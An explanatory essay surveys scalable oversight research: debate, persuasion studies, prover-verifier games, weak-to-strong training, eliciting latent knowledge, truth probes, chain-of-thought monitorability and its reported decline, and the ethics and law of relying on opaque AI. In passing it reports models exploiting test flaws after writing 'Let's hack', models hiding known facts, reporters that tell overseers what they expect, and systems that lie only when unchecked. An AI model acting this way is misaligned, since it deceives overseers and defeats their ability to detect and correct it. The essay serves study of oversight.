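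*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a less adversarial alternative to debate, in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this method improved the weakest judge's results by an average of 6.3 percent but made those of two stronger judges slightly worse. If both models agree on a mistake, the judge may see no objection to it.

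### Whether people are convinced for good reasons

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. The debates were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

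| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people read a debate and take a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

This is encouraging, but people who read a debate alone were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong 50 percent of the time. They also began below 50 percent accuracy, which left them more room to improve than the group with one adviser. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement on those, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent.

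A person judging a debate can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI-written debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

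Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so a typical trick would probably have less effect. But training might select tricks in a similar way, since a system that wins with a trick will learn to use it again.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with some of the best human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could prepare for weeks. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a different topic did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the human persuaders did.

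Forty-three of the debaters returned after coaching that included practice against the AI, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost this advantage when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Before the restrictions, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The restrictions also reduced the number of factual claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12.

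In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. The effects on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

The total number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

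These conversations show that people's confidence is poor evidence that an AI system has told them the truth. They don't show that debate fails, because they had no opponent to point out errors. A debater could win people's confidence by making more claims than anyone can check, much as Kenton's critic did with an AI judge. A word limit reduced this advantage in both studies, but it doesn't help a judge tell true claims from false ones. In the example about primes, the debate ends with a number the judge can test, so the judge doesn't need to find Alice or Bob convincing. A debate depends more on persuasion when its final claim is harder to test.

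### Training systems to write solutions that others can check

Another approach is to train a system to write solutions that a weaker judge can check without an opponent's help. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small "verifier" model learned to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a separate role, incorrect ones that fooled it. The researchers repeated this several times, so the verifier had to learn to spot increasingly subtle errors.

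People with little time also became better at judging the honest solutions, although the deceptive ones misled them more. So a solution that is easy for a small model to follow may be easier for people too. But the training reduced the larger model's accuracy, because the clearest solutions were not always the ones it was best at finding.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the second learns to translate the solution into a form that others can check. The first model does not change, so it remains as accurate as before. The experiments suggest that the translations are clearer, but nobody has yet measured how much they help people.

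The judge needs more concepts for this approach than for debate, because the judge has to follow the whole solution and not just one disputed step. A translator could define an unfamiliar concept in familiar terms, as mathematicians do, but could not help with a concept that has no such definition. Like the Riemann proof, a clear solution may also leave out whatever concept led the model to its answer.

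### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger system on examples labelled by a weaker one, without anyone having to follow the stronger system's reasoning. The hope is that the stronger system will learn the intended task instead of copying the weaker one's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using older models in place of people. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the weaker model that supplied the labels. The results were weaker on chess puzzles and on predicting which answers people would prefer. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) notes that the stronger model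 sometimes learned to imitate the weaker model's errors.

Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible score" is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75, and the best possible score is 80, the training has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

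In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to improve the method. Two of the human researchers spent a week adjusting earlier techniques to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full-scale training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

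Wen and colleagues call one of the agents' ideas "alien". The idea is to select training examples whose labels fit the way the stronger model already groups similar examples. The researchers can describe this in a paragraph, so they understand it, even though it was unexpected. They could also score every attempt because they had the correct labels. People overseeing a system that knew more than anyone would not have such labels.

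This method can work even if the teacher lacks the student's concepts. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect as drawing out features that the student has already learned, so the teacher only needs to point to the right ones. But the teacher's labels must be better than guesses, which is impossible if it has no grasp of the distinction it is labeling. The labels may also fit two concepts equally well, such as "this answer is true" and "my teacher would think this answer is true". If the student learns the second, the teacher will not be able to see its mistakes.

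### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and the other system's is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning a contest between them is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

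A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. A system can be better at some tasks than at others, so Engels and colleagues estimated separately how general ability affects a model's skill as a judge and as a debater. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. This is hopeful because it suggests that a more capable judge helps oversight more than more capable debaters harm it.

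Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Shorter steps make each judgement easier, but every step has to succeed. If three independent steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, all three succeed only 73 percent of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time with the best number of steps, compared with 50 percent for a judge who tossed a coin. The success rate generally fell as the gap widened.

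These figures are extrapolations from models available in early 2025, and better debate methods could improve on them. But the questions were about things people can understand and state in ordinary English, so the figures do not measure how well a judge would do if the stronger system's case depended on a concept the judge lacked.

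## When a system's concepts do not match its overseers'

Debate works best when a dispute comes down to something the judge can test. But an AI system may contain information that would change its overseers' minds but never shows up in anything they can observe. Getting a system to report such information is called "eliciting latent knowledge".

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the locks and machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current view from a camera in the vault to predict what the camera would show after a given series of actions. The system considers many possible series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of.

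Most of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted video. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos would show a diamond, but the predictor could hardly predict the second one without taking the picture into account. So the predictor probably contains the information that the diamond is gone. Adding more cameras would help only until a plan fooled those too.

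Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system directly. They suggest adding a "reporter", a network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

1. Engineers collect scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened.
2. People answer questions about each scene, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs.
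3. One reporter that would pass finds whatever in the predictor tracks the diamond and puts it into English. This is the "direct translator".
4. Another works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer. This is the "human simulator".
5. People are right about every training scene, so both reporters answer every question correctly. The labels give training no reason to prefer the translator.

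| Scene | A person watching would say the diamond is there | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Yes | No | Yes |

Adding scenes like the third would make things worse. People would label them "yes", and training would penalise the translator for being right.

Better labels help up to a point. Someone could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the scene themselves, which would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still pass this test and then miss a theft that exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

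Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complicated reporters. This could favour the translator, which may be simpler because it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. They found a possible counterexample to this method and to every other one they tried.

They set a strict standard, rejecting a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. They do not show that ordinary training would produce the simulator, and they think translation might be the most natural thing for a network to learn. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

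### When nothing in the system corresponds to a diamond

An ontology here is the set of basic things and properties with which a mind or machine represents the world. An ontology mismatch arises when a system's internal concepts do not match its overseers' concepts. The mismatch is mild if the predictor records what is at every point in space, because the translator can search those points for the diamond. If the predictor represents only physical fields, the translator needs a much longer account of which patterns in the fields make up a diamond.

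Christiano and colleagues doubt that systems will differ from people in such a tidy way. They worry more that parts of a system's reasoning will have no short explanation and may not even look like abstractions to a person.

As the mismatch grows, the dictionary gets longer, but the simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how people think. Eventually the simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and a penalty for complexity selects the wrong reporter. The dictionary also becomes harder for people to check, because they would have to recognise a diamond in an unfamiliar model.

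A machine can face the same problem with its own goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes a machine that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and its new model may not include them, so it is unclear what the goal requires. Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world and not the readings, just as the vault's owner wants the diamond and not a picture of it.

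He proposes translating the goal instead. In his example, a machine believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program looks for a mapping between the two models that lets each one imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible. The machine can then value each new position like this:

value of new position = sum of (probability that it corresponds to an old position × value of that old position)

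The best mapping matched the first and last of the five new positions to the first and last of the old four. It matched the second to the old second and the fourth to the old third, and split the middle one almost evenly between the old second and third. The machine would therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

This case is easy because the machine can detect when it is at an end of the corridor. If its goal had been the third position of four, the same mapping would give the new fourth position full value and the middle one about half. These values seem reasonable, but nothing about the corridor makes them correct. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to be written out in full, which nobody can do for the human concept of a diamond.

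Some concepts survive a change of theory. Physicists redefined temperature in quantum terms, and thermometers still worked. Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, has no counterpart in modern chemistry. "Diamond" is probably more like temperature than phlogiston, especially if capable learners tend to share concepts, but the concepts behind some of the things people care about may be less likely to survive.

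### Looking for a system's own judgement of truth

Researchers have tried to find out what a language model represents as true without relying on its output. They use probes, which are simple formulas applied to the model's internal values. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), most studies find that a weighted sum of those values is enough to distinguish truths from falsehoods.

A probe trained on human labels can fail in the same way as the reporter, so Burns, Ye and colleagues developed one in 2022 that needed no labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and adjusted the probe to make this quantity small:

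(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

Here p is the probability the probe gives to each answer. The first part is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

However, "what a person would believe" fits the formula as well as "what is true" does, because someone who is sure the answer is yes is also sure it isn't no. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is a practical problem. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the text, the probes could pick up that opinion instead of the right answer.

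Probes have done better at detecting when a model's answer differs from what the model represents internally. In 2023, Mallen and Belrose trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The models separated true from false statements less well when Bob appeared. The best probe recovered 89 percent of that difference, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train it. The second result is encouraging because overseers would have to train a probe on easy questions and hope that it worked on hard ones.

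More recent methods try to get the model itself to reveal what it represents. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, adapted its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and had the model continue it, which often revealed the secret without examining the model's internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within a model to report on the model's internal states, instead of using a separate decoder.

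*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the human simulator more directly. During training, developers tell the model how good its evaluator is, over a range of quality, and then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The method depends on the model extending the pattern past the best evaluator that people can provide, and nobody can check whether it does so correctly.

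All of these experiments need questions whose answers the researchers know. *MechELK* (2026), for instance, uses 817 questions on which models trained on human text tend to repeat common falsehoods, and 1,200 factual questions for quirky models. The first set can expose a reporter that imitates the average person, but one that imitates a well-informed person would pass. None of the experiments involves a fact that people would need a new concept to state, so they are good tests of whether a method can recover the truth when a model gives a false answer, but poor tests of whether it can translate an answer that depends on concepts people lack.

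### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Overseers may not need a probe if a system reasons in words. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety. Its many authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

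The argument depends on how most language models work. To produce each word, the network passes information through a fixed number of layers, always in the same direction. A result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only by becoming part of the text, which the network reads before producing the next word. A long enough series of steps therefore has to go through the text, much as a person needs paper for a long calculation. On easier tasks, models don't need to write anything down but often do anyway. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

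A model might not use the words in its reasoning the way people do. Korbak and colleagues think models usually do at present, because they learn to write from human text. Training could change this. Developers might reward answers so heavily that the reasoning drifts away from readable English, or train the reasoning itself to look good, so that it no longer reflects how the model reached its answer. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also advises developers to avoid training the reasoning to look good, all else being equal.

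Written reasoning helps overseers who lack a system's concepts, because the model has already put its intermediate results into human language. But a model could write "this option looks better" after a judgement that used a concept no human has. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to notice such gaps by scoring "legibility", whether a person can follow the text, and "coverage", whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A missing concept should lower the coverage score, although skipped steps would lower it too. Several leading models scored highly on both measures when answering difficult questions.

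OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reported fairly positive results. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and see whether a second model can tell from the reasoning that the hint was responsible. Across 24 test environments, reading the reasoning was nearly always much more informative than watching only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that wrote a lot could often perform as well as a large model that wrote little, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

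That cost gives developers a reason to shorten the reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write less and had another model rate the result out of 4 for legibility and coverage combined. On a set of science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then rewarded the model when its answer was easier to predict from the reasoning that led to it than from the reasoning in its other attempts at the same question. This recovered 56 percent of the lost score and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues conclude that written reasoning, like a network's other internal representations, contains what helps produce a good answer, which is not necessarily what an overseer needs.

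The newest large models have been harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report, which calls the decrease "substantial" and finds it at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore cannot fully explain the decrease.

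In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied the last two and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. The outlook was more hopeful in 2025, when two large training runs had shown no serious decline in monitorability.

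### What would be lost without the words

Some designs would let a model reason at length in its internal states, which people have nicknamed "neuralese". In September 2026, journalists reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", which generally means passing information through the same layers several times before producing a word. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that Pachocki said OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was also one of the researchers who asked developers, in the 2025 paper, to report on monitorability.

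Without written reasoning, overseers would have only long lists of numbers. They would need a probe or a reporter to interpret the numbers, and would again have to ask whether it was translating the system's reasoning or predicting what overseers would believe. They would also lose the chance to notice an unexpected plan by reading, and a probe detects only what someone built it to detect.

Not every new design has this effect. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts and revises a whole block of text at once instead of writing one word after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary version, perhaps because it still wrote the blocks in order and could read the earlier ones. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, wants companies to disclose their models' "opaque serial depth", a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a design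 allows without any of it appearing in the text. Outsiders would then know how much reasoning could be hidden, but not whether they would understand it.

### Whether overseers need only their own concepts

Christiano and colleagues give an optimistic reply to the whole problem. The vault's owner needs to know whether the diamond is there, but doesn't need to understand the thief's method. Similarly, they argue, people may be able to use powerful AI safely if it truthfully answers plain questions about whether they are alive, healthy and free to make up their own minds. People could leave harder questions to their future selves, who would have had time to learn more. Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation.

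One of their examples involves overseers who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. The overseers could not ask about viruses, but they could ask whether fewer people would fall ill if they closed the schools for a month, and a truthful answer would be useful. Many dangers that people cannot describe have effects that they can describe. The reply also greatly reduces the number of concepts that a translator has to cover, although the translator must still translate "healthy" correctly and is still difficult to train.

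The reply is weaker when the harm changes the people who will later judge it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement so well designed that five years later the viewer decides to devote his life to making paperclips. He is healthy at every stage and sincerely approves of what he is doing. No plain question would reveal a problem, and the researchers concede that narrow elicitation would not detect it.

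They suggest comparing the viewer with versions of himself who saw other advertisements that he would have considered just as good. Nearly all of them would think the paperclips were a bad idea, so the AI should discount the one who doesn't. Nobody would have to understand how the advertisement worked. But they also describe a case where this method fails. Suppose people slowly lose their reason in any atmosphere slightly different from the earth's. If the AI compared versions of a person across possible atmospheres, the sane one would be the exception, and the AI would discount him.

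One proposal is to have the AI favour conditions like those people are adapted to. That should protect the air, because people know they need it. It is less clear that it would protect a condition people depend on but have no concept of, because the AI would have to judge which differences from the past matter, and its overseers could not check that judgement.

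## Whether people should rely on a mind they cannot follow

Overseers who cannot check an AI system's judgement still have to decide whether to act on it. They could rely on any system with a good enough record, as patients rely on doctors. They could act only on answers they can check. Or they could refuse to build or use systems that nobody understands.

### Trusting an expert

People already take a great deal on trust. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. With enough time and training, he could get the evidence for any one of them, but never for all of them. Relativity might be beyond him even with training, given his "desperate and losing struggle" with first-year calculus.

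Hardwig thinks these beliefs are rational anyway, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and research, so he can have them even if he is unable to understand the expert's evidence.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and one group spent roughly 60 person-years analysing about a third of it. No single person could have done the experiment, so if people could know only what they had checked themselves, nobody would know its result.

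He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but has to let the expert judge whether it is any good. The layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if there are grounds to distrust the expert, for example because the expert may be lying or have a stake in the outcome.

A person who cannot follow a very capable AI system seems to be in Hardwig's position with relativity. But Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For relativity, it ends with physicists, who can test each other's arguments and so detect a colleague's bias or dishonesty. If no human can follow an AI system, no human can test its arguments in this way. Other AI systems could check its work, but they might make the same mistakes if they had similar training.

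### What a clean record shows

Without such colleagues, people have to depend more on the system's record. Suppose overseers pick 300 of its answers at random, check them and find no mistakes. If the system were wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of this would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a system gets 1 percent of its answers wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct is just under 5 percent, and a higher error rate would make it smaller. Overseers who check 300 answers and find no mistakes can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. That rate is fine for recommending films but not for running a power station. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so overseers would need to check about three million answers without finding a mistake to show that errors are rarer than one in a million.

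The calculation holds only for questions like those in the sample, and the sample never includes answers that nobody can check. Suppose these make up a tenth of all answers. The system could be wrong about all of them and about 1 percent of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10.9 percent. Checking more of the rest would never bring this upper limit on the error rate below 10 percent.

People sometimes have good reason to trust a system in cases they haven't checked because it did well in the cases they have. Someone who has tested a calculator on small sums can trust it with large ones, because it uses the same method for both. People who don't understand a trained network's methods can't be confident that it does the same.

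Overseers can partly get around the problem by asking questions whose answers they can't work out now but can check later, such as how an experiment will turn out. This would give the system a track record on problems beyond the overseers' ability, though not on questions that nobody can ever check.

A dishonest system is harder to detect than a careless one. A system that made random mistakes 5 percent of the time would have about a one-in-five-million chance of passing 300 checks in a row. A system that lied only when nobody could check would pass them as easily as an honest one, so people could not use a clean record to tell those two apart.

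Surprise checks would help if the system could not recognise them. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects models to seem increasingly well behaved even when they are not. If that is right, a good test record will become weaker evidence of good behaviour as models improve.

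An AI's good record can also make its overseers careless. A briefing from the House of Lords Library describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising appropriate oversight. A company that has found nothing wrong in 300 checks has an obvious reason to pay for fewer.

### Acting only on what people can check

Under a stricter rule, people would treat every answer from an AI system as a suggestion until somebody had verified it. They wouldn't need to understand the system's reasoning. The Riemann proof would pass, and so would a drug that a clinical trial showed to work, even if nobody knew why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

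The rule avoids the main weakness of relying on a record, but it can be too strict, because refusing to act on an answer can be more dangerous than acting on it. For example, a system with an excellent record might warn that a dam will burst tonight, and the engineers might not be able to follow its calculation in time. If an unnecessary evacuation would do a thousandth of the harm of a flood with everyone at home, people should leave even if the warning has only a 1 in 500 chance of being right.

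The rule can also be too lax, because people may check the wrong thing. The vault owner in the previous section checks the predicted video, which shows a diamond.

### Not building such systems

Some people conclude that nobody should build a system much more capable than its overseers. RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, by a former British defence secretary, calls for a ban. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that even developers do not know how to control AI that is smarter than they are. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, similarly told the prime minister in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

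The best argument for a ban is that the other two policies can fail once the system exists, and people may be unable to withdraw a very capable system that has gone wrong. If they postpone building one, they can still change their minds later.

A ban on all AI that people cannot fully understand would be too broad. It would cover most of the AI they already use, as well as harmless systems like AlphaZero, which nobody fully understands. The case for a ban is much stronger for systems that could do irreversible harm and whose behaviour people cannot check. Even then, a ban would delay whatever good those systems might do, and it would work only if other developers obeyed it too.

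### "You could not understand the reason"

A system might tell its overseers that its advice is right but that they could not understand why. This could be true. The explanation might be too long for anyone to read, or depend on a concept that people lack. But a system that was mistaken or lying could say exactly the same thing. The statement should change people's confidence in the advice like this:

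new odds that the advice is right = old odds × (chance of the statement if the advice is right ÷ chance of the statement if it is wrong)

If the statement is equally likely whether the advice is right or wrong, the odds that the advice is right stay the same. But the statement might be more likely when the advice is wrong, since it is a convenient way to end an argument. If it were twice as likely, advice that seemed to have an even chance of being right would now have a 1 in 3 chance.

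Aquinas sought independent support for revelation, and overseers need the same for a claim they cannot understand. They can check whether a system's predictions come true, or whether systems with different training agree. A truthful system could often help by describing something people would observe if its advice were wrong. Feeling convinced is not enough, because AI systems can be more persuasive than champion debaters.

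Someone who has good reason to believe a piece of advice may still have no duty to obey it. A surgeon can know far more than a patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. The political philosopher David Estlund argues similarly that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

### Whether moral claims are different

Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and he mentions moral reasoning as a case where people talk as equals. Many moral claims are partly factual. One example is a system's claim that farmers should stop using a pesticide because it kills the fish in a river. Biologists can check whether the pesticide kills the fish, but they cannot check in the same way how much the fish matter compared with the harvest.

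An AI system's record on moral questions is hard to interpret, because overseers could grade 300 moral answers only by comparing them with their own opinions. A perfect score would show that the system agreed with them or could predict what they thought. It would be little evidence that the system was right when it claimed to understand more than they do.

A defender of reliance can answer that human moral opinions have often been terrible. Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, so a wiser mind that condemned it would have seemed wrong to them. But abolitionists gave reasons that other people could understand, including enslaved people's accounts of their lives, and many changed their minds. This history is a good reason to listen to unfamiliar moral arguments, but not to obey a moral instruction that comes without an argument.

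People also owe each other reasons for their moral decisions in a way that they don't owe each other the details of chemistry. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug can reasonably say that the laboratory had labelled it as safe, but a judge who sends someone to prison cannot just say that a reliable system found the punishment fair. Anyone who, like Lessing, would rather seek the truth than be handed it has a further reason to want the argument.

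None of this shows that moral truths must be within human reach. If there are such truths, a better mind might know some that we don't, but people would have much less independent evidence that it did.

### Decisions that bind people who cannot follow them

The judge's case raises a question about authority as well as morality. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer programs structure how people make decisions. His main argument has two premises.

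1. Legitimate public decisions must come from procedures that people can take part in and understand.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where a program puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products share a shelf. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything without the program's directions. He fears that tax offices and courts could become like this. Even if citizens know that a program is good at catching tax evaders, he argues, they must also be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they don't need every detail.

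He admits that algorithms often make better decisions than officials and could be less biased, so we have to weigh the loss of understanding against these benefits. He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers can do little with a system they cannot interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, citizens end up depending on the specialists. Reviewers can also make decisions worse. In teams of people and chess programs, top players could hurt their team by overruling the program too often.

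One could reply that people already accept many authorities whose reasoning they cannot follow. Few borrowers, for example, could follow the economic models that a central bank uses to set interest rates. Danaher answers that this dependence on experts is a compromise that people should reduce if they can, and that algorithms may make it worse. But if today's decisions are legitimate despite this dependence, legitimacy cannot require every citizen to understand them.

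A more modest requirement is that someone independent can examine the reasons on a citizen's behalf. A defendant who knows no statistics can hire an expert to challenge the DNA evidence. If no human could follow a system's reasons, no expert could challenge them in this way. So the requirement can be met for systems that specialists understand, but not for the kind of mind at issue here.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the government's duties to them. A program that nobody understood might decide which potholes to repair first without wronging anyone. But if it refused someone a pension, that person would need grounds for an appeal.

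### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those for choosing staff or assessing borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to ignore the output or stop the system, and must stay aware that they may be inclined to trust it too much.

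This requires some understanding of the system, but not of every step in its reasoning. A bank employee could know that a low score means a high risk of default, and that the scores are unreliable for self-employed people, without knowing how the program reached a particular score. Article 86 comes closer to what Danaher wants, because it gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

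Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The oversight duties themselves have not changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the legislators mainly gave themselves more time.

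On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

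The proposal is not yet binding on anyone, and it does not require people to follow a system's reasoning. They do have to recognise when something is going wrong, which can be just as hard. Under either set of rules, a stop button would not help overseers who could not tell when to press it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods.
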